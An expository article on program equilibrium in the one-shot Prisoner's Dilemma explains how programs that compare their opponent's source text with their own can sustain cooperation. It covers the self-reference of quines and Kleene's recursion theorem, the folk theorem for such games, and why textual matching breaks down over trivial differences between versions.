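# Comparing the text or the behaviour of programs in games of commitment

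## What is a program strategy, and what can it react to?

A program game is a game in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program reads the text of the other players' programs and then outputs an action for its own player. Game theorists have studied such games since the 1980s, largely because they let a player commit to cooperating on the condition that the opponent's program is the same as the player's own, which ordinary games cannot express. "The same" can mean that the two programs consist of the same characters in the same order, or that they respond identically to every opponent, even if their text differs. A computer can easily check whether the characters match, but sameness of response is hard to define and, in general, impossible to check.

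### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the literature uses one example, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers and the story come from an early version of *Program Equilibrium*, a paper by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge. Police question two suspects separately about a crime that carries five years in prison. If both stay silent, there is little evidence, so each serves two years. If only one talks, that suspect goes free and the other serves five. If both talk, each serves four. A payoff is the maximum sentence minus the years served, and "cooperating" means cooperating with the other prisoner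 by staying silent, not with the police.

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection gives the higher payoff in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. Randomising does not help, because any probability a player puts on cooperating lowers that player's expected payoff. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each, but either one could then get 5 by defecting.

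The exact numbers matter little. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) requires only that a player's payoff be highest for defecting alone, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard (1988) uses 3, 2, 1 and 0, and calls dominance the most powerful argument for defection because it does not depend on what the other player does.

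If the same two players meet repeatedly with no fixed end, each can punish a defection in later rounds, and cooperation becomes an equilibrium. In a single round, neither player can make that threat. Each prisoner wants to say, as van der Hoek and colleagues put it, "I'll cooperate if he will", but the only available actions are C and D, and neither depends on what the other player does. Letting one player move second, after seeing the other's choice, would not help, because defection would still give the second mover a higher payoff whatever the first mover chose. Each player needs to be bound in advance by a rule that refers to the rule binding the other.

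### Why the rules have to be programs

*Observable Strategies* (Wärneryd, 2009) shows that simply assuming players can see each other's strategies is incoherent if they may use any rule they like. Wärneryd criticises a proposal by the philosopher David Gauthier, in which each player publicly adopts one of two dispositions. A constrained maximiser cooperates with other constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else. A straightforward maximiser always defects. In this setup, cooperation between two constrained maximisers looks like an equilibrium.

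Two visible dispositions allow four ways of responding to them, but Gauthier's game contains only two. One of the missing rules cooperates with everybody; the other cooperates with straightforward maximisers and defects against constrained ones. Adding these rules makes four dispositions, which allow sixteen possible responses. If all sixteen are included as dispositions, there are 65,536 possible responses. However many times this is repeated, the game will still lack some of the possible responses to the dispositions in it.

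Starting from an infinite list does not help either. Suppose some set S contained every possible rule for responding to members of S. We can define a new rule that responds to each rule s in S with a different action from the one s takes in response to itself. The new rule differs from every s in how it responds to s, so it is not in S, which contradicts the assumption that S contained every such rule. This is Cantor's diagonal argument, which mathematicians also use to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

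Programs avoid the difficulty by restricting the rules. A grammar fixes which texts count as programs before anyone asks how to respond to them, and a player can use a response only if some program in the language produces it. Many conceivable rules then have no program. The diagonal rule shows what can go wrong when a programmer tries to write one. The program would read the opponent's text, run that text on itself, and output the opposite action. Given its own text, it would start running itself on itself and never finish.

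### The program game

Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), traces the possibility of such games to John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a computer program has two roles. It is a set of instructions that a machine carries out, and it is also a file, a string of characters that the same program or another one can read and compare. A program can commit its owner to an action because a machine carries it out, and the opponent's commitment can refer to that program because its text can be read. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both do, but each would rather be the only one who does not.

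Some notation makes the game exact. Following van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, the journal version of the paper with the prisoners, let ℓ stand for a source text, the program as a string of characters. Let ℓ stand for the program's behaviour, the function that takes an opponent's source text and returns an action. If player 1 submits ℓ₁ and player 2 submits ℓ₂, then player 1's action is ℓ₁(ℓ₂) and player 2's action is ℓ₂(ℓ₁). The payoff table turns the two actions into payoffs, U₁(ℓ₁, ℓ₂) and U₂(ℓ₁, ℓ₂). (In the original notation each program also receives its own text as an input. Here a program's own text counts as part of the program, a choice that affects which programs have equal behaviour.)

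A pair of texts is a program equilibrium if no player gains by submitting a different text alone:

- U₁(ℓ₁, ℓ₂) ≥ U₁(ℓ, ℓ₂) for every permitted text ℓ, and
- U₂(ℓ₁, ℓ₂) ≥ U₂(ℓ₁, ℓ) for every permitted text ℓ.

This is Nash equilibrium applied to the choice of programs instead of the choice of C or D. The definition extends to any number of players. Some recent work, including *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), uses the name "open-source game" for the same setting.

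The simplest programs ignore their input. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program that always cooperates CooperateBot and the one that always defects DefectBot. If the language contained only these two programs, the program game would be the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. A richer language adds equilibria, but two copies of DefectBot are still in equilibrium, as Duclaux and colleagues note, because no program can earn more than 1 against one that always defects. Program games therefore make cooperation possible between players who pick suitable programs, but do not force it.

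A program needs to stop, because one that runs forever outputs no action, and payoffs can't be assigned without one. Programs can easily fail to stop, since the most natural program to write simulates the opponent to find out what it will do. Howard points out that when two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever answers. Howard therefore requires every program to answer within a set time or number of steps. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, in which every program stops, and gives a very bad payoff to any player whose program contains a syntax error. Duclaux and colleagues set a slightly weaker requirement, that each permitted program must finish when it reads any other permitted program, whatever it might do on other inputs. Another convention assigns a default action to a player whose program fails to answer. Stricter rules also exclude some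 of the programs a player might want to use.

### Text and behaviour

A program strategy can react to anything that can be computed from the opponent's text. For example, it could cooperate with programs shorter than a hundred characters, or with programs that contain the word "peace". It cannot observe the opponent's action, because there is no action yet when the two programs start, so it has to work out what the opponent will do from the text.

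A program's text determines almost all of its behaviour, but many different texts can produce the same behaviour. The two programs below are in the style of the pseudo-code that van der Hoek and colleagues use. HisProgram holds the opponent's text, MyProgram holds the program's own text, and == tests whether two strings are identical.

```
DO(DEFECT);
```

```
IF HisProgram == MyProgram THEN
  DO(DEFECT);
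ELSE
  DO(DEFECT);
END-IF.
```

The shorter program defects at once. The longer one compares the opponent's text with its own, then defects whatever the result. Their texts, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, are different, but both programs act the same way against every opponent. There are infinitely many texts with this behaviour, because one can always add more tests whose results the program ignores.

Programs with the same text always behave identically, because the text determines the behaviour, but very different texts can also produce the same behaviour. Two programs have the same behaviour only if they act the same way against every opponent. For example, DefectBot and a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself both defect against CooperateBot. Their behaviours still differ, because DefectBot defects against a copy of the second program, while the second program cooperates with it.

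An opponent can therefore treat two behaviourally identical programs differently. A program that cooperates only with texts of fewer than twenty characters would cooperate with the shorter defector above and defect against the longer one. The rules of the program game allow this, because the input is a text and a program's output can depend on how that text is spelled.

A player who wants to cooperate with "the same program" therefore has to decide which sameness to write into the condition. Van der Hoek and colleagues put the two candidates next to each other. For a player i facing an opponent j, they are:

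| Comparison | Test in the program | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Textual, or syntactic | `HisProgram == MyProgram` | C if ℓⱼ = ℓᵢ, otherwise D |
| Behavioural, or semantic | `[[HisProgram]] == [[MyProgram]]` | C if ℓⱼ = ℓᵢ, otherwise D |

For the two defecting programs, the textual test returns "different" and the behavioural test returns "same". A text matcher, the program built on the textual test, needs only a string comparison and a way to refer to its own text. The behavioural rule looks just as short, but its double brackets stand for an operation that takes a text and returns the entire function it computes, over all possible opponents. Van der Hoek and colleagues say that no realistic programming language offers such an operation. For now, the line in the table only specifies what a behaviour matcher should do, and whether any program does it is an open question.

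### Who thought of it, and when

The intuition that sameness could justify cooperation predates program strategies. Howard credits it to Anatol Rapoport, who argued in 1966 that two fully rational players in identical positions must reach the same decision, as two good students get the same answer to a sum, so each does better by choosing C. The argument's weak point is that nobody had defined "rational" well enough to determine what such a player would do. Replacing the players with programs removes the need to define rationality.

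The earliest known construction is in Preston McAfee's unpublished 1984 paper, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". According to Barasz and colleagues, it describes an algorithm that always returns an answer, cooperates with itself and never cooperates with an opponent that defects. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, whose bibliography includes McAfee's paper, then suggested that computing machines exchange their Gödel numbers before playing a game. A machine's Gödel number is an integer that encodes its full description. Binmore did not conclude that this exchange could lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which he regarded as irrational.

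J. V. Howard credits Binmore with the idea of recognising an opponent's type, and with the picture of players who have their Gödel numbers "written on their foreheads". Howard's 1988 article added a short BASIC program that reads another program and prints "Same Program" or "Different Program". Howard learned of McAfee's result only as the article was going to press. (Nigel Howard, whose "metagames" of 1971 already let one player's choice depend on another's strategy, is a different author.) Ariel Rubinstein returned to self-recognising machines in 1998. In 2004 Tennenholtz, coming from computer science, named program equilibrium and gave it its general definition.

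All of these self-recognising programs compare texts. Howard had noticed that a few extra spaces were enough to stop a program from recognising an otherwise identical copy of itself, but van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge wrote the textual and behavioural conditions as alternative formulas, in the 2010 version of their paper and again in the journal version, which appeared online in 2011 and in print in 2013.

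## How does matching source text produce cooperation, and why is it simple?

The text matcher, which cooperates only with an opponent whose source text equals its own, takes five lines in the pseudo-code of van der Hoek and colleagues:

```
IF HisProgram == MyProgram THEN
  DO(COOPERATE);
ELSE
  DO(DEFECT);
END-IF.
```

If both players submit this text, the two strings match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. We can check that this is an equilibrium by keeping player 2's program fixed and changing player 1's. Any other text fails to match, so player 2's program defects. Player 1's new program can then cooperate or defect.

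| Player 1 submits | Player 1's action | Player 2's action | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text matcher | C | C | 3, 3 |
| Another text that cooperates here | C | D | 0, 5 |
| Another text that defects here | D | D | 1, 1 |

Every deviation lowers player 1's payoff by at least 2. A program that randomises gets an expected payoff between 0 and 1, which is no better than defecting outright. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for player 2, and two text matchers form a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz proves this for any Prisoner's Dilemma by showing that a deviator gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is lower than that for mutual cooperation.

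Player 1 cannot get the payoff of 5, which requires defecting while player 2 cooperates. Player 2's text matcher cooperates only if player 1 submits the same text, and in that case player 1's program cooperates too.

Defection is still the dominant action, but players in the program game choose programs, and the choice of program can change what the opponent does. Against a text matcher, DefectBot earns 1 and another text matcher earns 3. The text matcher is not the best program against every opponent, though. Against a program that cooperates only with the exact text of DefectBot, DefectBot would earn 5 and the text matcher 1.

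### How a program can contain its own text

The first line uses `MyProgram`, but the rules give each program its opponent's text and not necessarily its own. Nakayama points out in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* that the existence of a self-recognising program therefore needs a proof. A program can't include its full text as a quoted string to compare with the opponent's text, because a finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself and anything else. Adding the copy makes the program longer, so the copy no longer matches it.

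Howard gets round this with a text in two parts. The first part consists of instructions in plain English. The second part consists of the same instructions again, in quotation marks. The instructions amount to this:

1. Check that the opponent's text begins with the passage that stands in quotation marks at the end of these instructions.
2. Check that the rest of the opponent's text is that same passage in quotation marks.
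3. If both checks succeed, declare the two texts the same. Otherwise declare them different.

If I stands for the instructions, Howard's whole text is I"I", and only that same text passes both checks. If the instructions are 400 characters long, the whole text has 802 characters, counting the quotation marks, but it stores only a 400-character copy. That copy is enough because the algorithm uses it twice, first to check the opponent's instructions and then to check the opponent's quotation.

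Howard's BASIC program works the same way in 37 lines. Lines 10 to 180 contain eighteen instructions. Lines 190 to 360 repeat those instructions as DATA statements, which is how BASIC stores text for a program to read, and line 370 is END. The program reads its stored text twice. The first time, it puts a line number in front of each stored instruction and compares the result with the next line of the opponent's program. The second time, it also inserts the word DATA, because lines 190 to 360 of a matching program are DATA statements. It stops at the first mismatch and reports that the opponent's program is different. To make this a text matcher, a programmer only has to replace the two printed verdicts with the actions C and D, both in the instructions and in the stored copy.

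J. Graaskamp entered an earlier program in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It was designed to recognise a copy of itself from the first 56 moves, without reading any text. This method can't work in a one-shot game, which has no earlier moves.

The general result behind Howard's construction is Kleene's second recursion theorem. It guarantees that for every computable procedure that takes a program's text and a further input, there is a program that takes only the further input and does what the procedure would do if also given that program's own text. A programmer can therefore write "my own text" in a specification and be sure that some program meets it. For the text matcher, the procedure takes two texts and outputs C if they are equal and D if they are not. The theorem then guarantees that some program applies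 this test to its own text and the opponent's.

Stephen Kleene published the theorem in 1938. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, notes that it took up the last two lines of a section in a short paper, proof included. The proof uses code numbers, which stand for program texts. Let f be any computable procedure that takes a code number and an input x. Then:

1. Write a program e that takes two inputs, t and x. It first works out the code number of the program obtained by fixing the first input of program t at t. It then applies f to that code number and x.
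2. Fix the first input of e at e's own code number, and let z be the resulting program.
3. Running z on x means running e on the pair (e, x). By step 1, this applies f to x and the code number of "e with its first input fixed at e", which is z.

So z(x) = f(z, x), as the theorem requires. Program e corresponds to Howard's instructions, and fixing its first input at its own code number corresponds to adding the instructions in quotation marks. Moschovakis uses the same theorem to show that some Turing machine, started on a blank tape, prints its own description. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues describe the text matcher's self-reference as "quining" in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*.

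Tennenholtz's language makes all of this unnecessary by supplying the program's own text under the keyword MY PROGRAM. With two players, even the keyword is unnecessary, because the program can test whether P1 = P2, where P1 and P2 are the texts that players 1 and 2 submitted. The computer already holds both texts and can compare them in a single instruction, so the language needs no loops. Howard's program does need loops, but it shows that cooperation does not depend on the keyword and is possible in any language that can read, store and compare strings.

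### Five text matchers among five defectors

Howard, who calls the text matcher MIRROR, imagined a tournament to compare it with unconditional defection. Five copies of MIRROR and five defectors each play the other nine programs once. Under Howard's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each player 1.

Each player plays nine games. A defector earns 1 in each, because none of its opponents cooperates with it, and finishes with 9 points. A MIRROR player earns 2 in each of its four games against other MIRROR players and 1 in each of its five games against defectors, for a total of 13. If mutual cooperation earned each player 3, as in the subject's standard example, the MIRROR player would finish with 17 points and the defector would still have 9.

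With m MIRROR players and n defectors, each MIRROR player earns 2(m − 1) + n and each defector earns m + n − 1, a difference of m − 1. A single MIRROR player therefore earns the same as the defectors, since it has no copy to cooperate with, and two are enough to earn more. MIRROR loses nothing while it is rare, because it defects against defectors.

Nakayama's *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* turns this into a result about evolution by adding the text matcher to the two ordinary actions. In this game, a player who defects while the other cooperates gets 4.

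| | Always C | Always D | Text matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **Always D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Text matcher** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

This game has two Nash equilibria in which the players choose the same strategy. In one, both are defectors, and in the other, both are text matchers. Only the text matcher is evolutionarily stable, which means that a small group of newcomers cannot spread through a population that uses it. Any newcomer in the table earns at most 1 against text matchers, while text matchers earn 3 against each other. Text matchers can spread through a population of defectors, because they earn 1 against defectors, as defectors do, but 3 when they meet each other.

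Howard argues that two MIRROR players are still separate players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though they run the same program, partly because of their payoffs. Each counts only its own points and would gain if it could defect against a cooperating opponent. If they were instead relatives who shared an interest in their combined payoff, mutual cooperation would be worth 4 to each, a single defection 3 to each and mutual defection 2 to each. Cooperation would then be the better action whatever the other did, and there would be no dilemma.

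Howard also shows that players need not be identical to cooperate by recognition. A small change to the algorithm produces two different programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other, although neither recognises a copy of itself. Each program must then be able to reconstruct the other's text, which the two-part method also makes possible.

### Unequal agreements and games with many players

Mutual cooperation gives both players the same payoff, but textual comparison can also enforce unequal agreements, in games with any finite number of players and actions. Tennenholtz proved that players can carry out any combination of actions, including randomised ones, in a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest the other players can hold them to when they respond as well as possible.

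The proof uses one program, which all n players submit. It works as follows:

1. The text contains a table with an agreed action for each player. For each player who might deviate, the table also lists the actions with which the others would hold that player to the minimax payoff.
2. The keyword MY INDEX gives the number of the player who submitted this copy, so copies of one text can play different roles.
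3. The program compares its own text with the text of each other player in turn.
4. If player k's text differs, the program looks up its own part in the punishment of player k, carries it out and stops.
5. If all the texts match, the program carries out its agreed action.

When everyone submits the text, all comparisons succeed and everyone does what they agreed. If one player submits anything else, all the other programs detect the difference and jointly punish that player, who then gets at most the minimax payoff. This is no more than the player would have got under the agreement. If two players deviate at once, the program punishes the one with the lower number, but this rule doesn't affect the equilibrium, which only requires that no player can gain by deviating alone.

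For an unequal example, go back to the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose the players agree that player 1 will cooperate half the time and player 2 will always cooperate. Their shared program could read:

```
IF MyIndex == 1 THEN
  IF P2 == MyProgram THEN
    DO(COOPERATE with probability 1/2, otherwise DEFECT);
  ELSE
    DO(DEFECT);
  END-IF;
ELSE
  IF P1 == MyProgram THEN
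    DO(COOPERATE);
  ELSE
    DO(DEFECT);
  END-IF;
END-IF.
```

Player 1's expected payoff is ½ × 3 + ½ × 5 = 4, and Player 2's is ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5. Each player's minimax payoff is 1, because the worst the opponent can do is defect, and the best reply to that is to defect too. The agreement favours Player 1, but either player would get at most 1 by submitting any other program.

The terms could be even harsher for player 2. If player 1 cooperates with probability p, the expected payoffs are 5 − 2p for player 1 and 3p for player 2. Player 2's expected payoff is at least 1 as long as p is at least 1/3, and when p is exactly 1/3, player 1 expects about 4.33. The theorem therefore gives a wide range of equilibria but no way to choose among them.

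Game theorists call similar results for repeated games "folk theorems". In those games the punishment comes in later rounds, whereas Tennenholtz's program punishes a deviator in the game's only round, because it can detect the deviation before anyone acts.

Tennenholtz mentions in a footnote that the theorem allows programs to randomise, but only separately from each other. This restriction makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where separate randomising can produce every average of the four payoff pairs that a shared coin could, but it matters in other games. Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together. Their payoffs are 2 and 1 if they both go to the theatre, 1 and 2 if they both go to the football, and 0 each if they spend the evening apart. By tossing one coin together, they could expect 1.5 each. Two programs that toss separate coins can't achieve this, because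 they will sometimes send the friends to different places.

Adam Kalai and colleagues removed the restriction for two players in 2010. According to Celik and Peters's *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, their result shows that two players can reach any joint mixture of actions that gives each of them at least the minimax payoff. The players do this by randomising over which program to submit. Suppose each friend privately tosses a coin to decide whether to submit version 0 or version 1 of a program. Both versions choose the theatre if the version numbers match and the football if they don't, so the friends always end up in the same place. Neither can improve the odds by picking a version deliberately, because the other friend's coin still makes a match as likely as a mismatch. If one friend submits any other text, the other's program responds with the minimax punishment.

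### Contracts that refer to each other's code numbers

In *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, Peters and Szentes (2012) apply the same idea to contracts, such as laws that grant something only to those who grant it in return. Their 2009 working paper gives the example of Pennsylvania, which exempts residents of another state from its income tax if that state has a "reciprocal" agreement. "Reciprocal" is hard to define. If it only means that the other state exempts Pennsylvanians, that state could do so unconditionally, and Pennsylvania would then have no reason to exempt its residents. The other state needs a law like Pennsylvania's, so the definition of a reciprocal law has to mention reciprocal laws.

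A contract that reacts directly to the other side's action can also fail to determine the outcome. Suppose each of two firms promises to charge a high price if the other does, and to sell at cost otherwise. They would keep their promises if both charged the high price, but also if both sold at cost. If each firm instead promised to undercut the other, they couldn't both keep their promises.

Peters and Szentes avoid these problems by making each contract depend on the text of the others, through its Gödel number. Their contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma starts as a text with a blank, x, which reads, in effect, "Cooperate if the other contract's number equals the number of the text you get by decoding x and writing x in its blank; otherwise defect." This text has its own number, g, and writing g in the blank completes the contract. The completed contract requires cooperation if the other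 contract's number equals that of the text you get by decoding g, which gives the original wording with its blank, and writing g in that blank. That text is the completed contract itself.

The blank is necessary because a contract generally cannot contain its own number directly. In the sentence "cooperate if the other contract's number is n", changing n also changes the sentence's number, so there is generally no n for which the two match. Howard's quotation marks, Kleene's program e and this contract all solve this problem by storing an incomplete text together with a rule for completing it.

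To cover more players and other games, Peters and Szentes use contracts that refer to one another, so that each player can have a different role. If exactly one player submits the wrong contract, the others punish that player. If nobody does, or if two or more do, the players who submitted the right contract carry out the agreed actions. Their theorem for games without private information resembles Tennenholtz's. When players do not randomise, an outcome can be an equilibrium if and only if it gives every player at least their minimax payoff.

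The word "exactly" is slightly stronger than what Tennenholtz proved. As Peters and Szentes point out, his proof shows how to reach every payoff at or above the minimax level, but does not exclude equilibria in which someone gets less. Two-player games have no such equilibria, because a player can always submit a program that ignores the opponent and randomises in the safest way, which secures the minimax payoff by von Neumann's minimax theorem. With three or more players, the others might read a deviator's program and coordinate a punishment tailored to it, leaving the deviator with less than the minimax payoff. Peters and Szentes rule this out by allowing a contract to narrow down a player's actions without fixing one, so that the player makes the final choice afterwards. A deviator can then submit a contract that rules nothing out, and choose freely once the other contracts have taken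 effect.

The result is weaker when players have private information about their own situations, because the contracts they offer can reveal what they would rather keep hidden. Peters and Szentes show that contracts of this kind support fewer outcomes than a central authority could arrange by collecting everyone's information and assigning the actions.

Their contracts can use any condition that can be stated in the language of arithmetic, including conditions that no computer can check. This avoids having to exclude programs that never stop. But the reciprocal contracts only compare numbers, so a Turing machine could carry them out.

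### Why the comparison is simple

Van der Hoek and colleagues write that textual comparison is computationally and semantically simple, and easy to implement. A computer compares the first character of each text, then the second, and so on until it finds a mismatch or reaches the end of a text. The number of comparisons therefore grows at most in proportion to the length of the shorter text. A text matcher of 1,000 characters needs at most 1,000 character comparisons and a check that the opponent's text ends in the same place, even if the opponent submits a program of a million characters. In a game with n players, Tennenholtz's program compares whole texts at most n − 1 times.

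The comparison is also guaranteed to finish, because both texts are finite and the text matcher never runs the opponent's program. The text matcher therefore returns a move even if the opponent's program contains an infinite loop.

Matching source text is semantically simple because it doesn't require interpreting the programs. To decide whether two strings are equal, a computer must be able to recognise the characters, but it doesn't need a definition of what any instruction does. A person who had never seen BASIC could correctly compare two BASIC listings. The test gives an answer even if the opponent submits nonsense. Peters and Szentes value their contracts for the same reason, since every finite text has a number, whether or not it makes sense as a contract. Two text matchers can therefore cooperate without anyone having to define when two programs mean the same thing.

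Textual comparison also detects every deviation. It rejects any program whose text differs at all, so no other program can pass as a text matcher, but it also rejects harmless changes such as an extra space. Howard compares this with what evolutionary biologists call the green-beard effect, in which a gene gives its carriers a visible label, such as a green beard, and also makes them help others who have the label. Such a gene is vulnerable to mutants that grow the beard and don't help. A text matcher avoids this problem because its label is the program itself, so an opponent that has the label also has the behaviour.

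LaVictoire and colleagues call a program unexploitable if no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. A text matcher is unexploitable because it cooperates only with its own text, which cooperates in return, so its owner never gets the payoff of 0. The unequal program above offers a weaker guarantee. Player 2 gets 0 half the time, because the agreement lets player 1 defect while player 2 cooperates. But player 1 still can't take more than the shared text allows. If player 1 submitted a program that always defected, its text would be different, and player 2's program would defect against it.

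## When does matching source text fail?

An extra space is enough to make two text matchers defect against each other. Howard explained this with the BASIC program from 1988. If someone copies the program, inserts some spaces in one of its lines, and makes the same change in the DATA statement that stores that line, the new program recognises its own copies as reliably as the old one did, but each version reports the other as different. Howard says that programs with the same text belong to the same "type". In a population with many types, players would cooperate only with their own type, even if the types differed by only a few spaces.

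Suppose ten text matchers each play the other nine once, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If all ten have the same text, each scores 27 points. If five of them have an extra space in their text, each player meets four opponents with the same text and five with different text, and scores 4 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 17. A text matcher would score the same if the five with different text were unconditional defectors. If all ten texts differ, each player scores 9.

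The result is worse if a programmer adds spaces to line 10 but forgets to update the stored copy in line 190. The program still runs, but it looks for the original text. It therefore cooperates with the original, which defects against it, and it defects against its own copies. Nakayama proves that every text matcher has a "self-sacrificing" counterpart like this, which has a different text but responds to every opponent exactly as the text matcher does. When the two programs meet, the text matcher gets 5 and the counterpart gets 0.

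### Why there is always another version

Differences other than spacing can also make text matching fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment, a note to human readers that the computer ignores, makes a text matcher defect against an otherwise identical program. So does renaming a variable, or writing `MyProgram == HisProgram` instead of `HisProgram == MyProgram`. Critch adds that a text matcher written in C++ and one written in Python will defect against each other. Players who exchange code numbers instead of texts have the same problem. Barasz and colleagues note that two text matchers would defect if their programmers used different Gödel numberings.

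Even players who copy their programs from Tennenholtz's paper could submit different ones. The paper contains the short program that tests whether P1 = P2 and the longer one with a table of punishments. If one player submits the short program and the other submits the long one, filled in to produce mutual cooperation, the texts don't match and both programs defect.

Every program has infinitely many equivalents, a result that computability theorists call the padding lemma. The lecture notes for Dartmouth's *Math 29* (2022) prove it for register machines, idealised computers that store whole numbers in registers and can add 1 to a register or subtract 1 from it. For any machine M and any whole number k, there is a machine that counts up to k in a register that M never uses, counts back down to zero, and then runs M. These machines all give the same answers as M, but each has a different description.

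The number of equivalent versions of a program grows quickly with length. Nakayama considers two instructions that a programmer can add to a program without changing what it computes. If each of n added instructions can be either of the two, there are 2ⁿ different texts, which is 1,024 for ten added instructions and more than a million for twenty.

If a programmer pads a text matcher but leaves its stored copy unchanged, the result is one of the self-sacrificing programs, because it still looks for the original text. A new text matcher has to look for its own new text, so it cooperates only with itself. There are infinitely many of these too, because there are infinitely many of the self-referential programs that Kleene's theorem guarantees, as Nakayama notes in the earlier paper on kinship.

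### What it costs to choose separately

Two players who both want to cooperate, and who both know about text matchers, still have to pick the same one. Suppose they know of N versions, and each player independently picks one at random, with equal probabilities. Whatever player 1 picks, player 2 picks the same version with probability 1/N. Both get 3 if the versions match and 1 if they don't, so each player expects

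3 × 1/N + 1 × (1 − 1/N) = 1 + 2/N.

| Number of versions | Chance of a match | Expected payoff for each player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.02 |

With ten versions, the players lose nine tenths of what they could have gained by cooperating.

Each version is in equilibrium with itself, so there are at least N equilibria in which both players get 3. The theory gives no reason to select one over another, since they all have the same payoffs. It is also an equilibrium for both players to pick a version at random with equal probability. If player 2 does this, all N versions give player 1 the same expected payoff, and no other text gives more than 1. The same holds for player 2, so neither player can do better by changing alone. Duclaux and colleagues make a similar point about repeated games, where one has to explain how players come to coordinate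 on cooperative equilibria as well as show that they exist.

Habit could settle which version players use. Suppose a share p of a large population uses version A and everyone else uses version B. A player with version A expects a payoff of 1 + 2p, and a player with version B expects 3 − 2p. If p is 0.9, these payoffs are 2.8 and 1.2, so the B players have a strong reason to switch. The same holds with A and B reversed, so players would settle on whichever version started out more common, even if the other were better written.

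Separate groups can therefore settle on different versions. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes cooperation between text matchers as "extremely fragile", and gives the example of someone from a different community who writes a slightly different program. If two communities use different versions, a member who switches to the other version gains as much in each game against outsiders as they lose in each game against their own community, so switching benefits only someone who plays more than half of their games against outsiders.

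### Agreeing on a file in advance

Players who can talk before the game can agree on a text or use a published one. Tennenholtz's model already assumes an agreed programming language.

An agreement to submit the same file doesn't need an enforcer. Two identical text matchers are in equilibrium, so a player who expects the other to submit the agreed file can only lose by submitting a different one.

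The players need to know whom they will meet, or at least which standard their opponents follow. Agreeing on a language is not enough, because a single language contains infinitely many text matchers. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of text matchers to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". The players also have to agree on the terms. Textual comparison can enforce unequal agreements, so each player would like to write the standard text. If two rival standards appear, the players again have to choose between them.

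A standard text is also hard to correct. Suppose someone finds a spelling mistake in one of its comments. The first player to submit the corrected file reduces both players' payoffs from 3 to 1. To avoid this, everyone would have to change files at the same time.

Barasz and colleagues consider giving each program a list of texts to cooperate with. An old version and a new one could then cooperate if each lists the other. If only the old version lists the new one, the old version's owner gets 0, so somebody has to check before the game that every program on the list will cooperate in return. They object that all the relevant reasoning then happens outside the program, which still can't tell whether to cooperate with an opponent that its author didn't foresee.

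### Rejecting differences that do no harm

Even when the players have agreed on a file, a stray space makes each of them lose 2 points, because the text matcher treats a typing error the same way as an attempt to cheat.

This strictness is defensible because a small difference in text can change what a program does. Changing the single word COOPERATE to DEFECT turns a text matcher into an unconditional defector. Renaming every variable changes far more characters but leaves the program's instructions equivalent. A program that accepted any text with only a few differences could therefore accept the defector and reject the harmless copy. Exact comparison rejects both, but players can avoid accidental differences by copying the agreed file exactly.

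This defence assumes every player has the exact file and nothing changes it before the game. A text editor that automatically tidies spacing would be enough to prevent cooperation. The defence also assumes players have no other reason to write different programs.

Wrongly rejecting a cooperator loses more points in a single game than wrongly accepting a defector. A text matcher that rejects a variant that would have cooperated with a more tolerant program gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. A tolerant program that accepts a defector by mistake gets 0 instead of 1, a loss of 1. But if a program is known to accept a particular defector, opponents can submit that defector and get 5, so the second mistake is likely to become more frequent. Howard sees a "genuine problem" in how to cooperate with a wider range of opponents without being open to exploitation by those who do not regard you as one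 of their type.

### Treating every other program alike

The text matcher checks only whether its opponent's source text is the same as its own. A mismatch gives no information about what the opponent will do, so the text matcher defects against DefectBot, CooperateBot and every program that would cooperate on some other condition.

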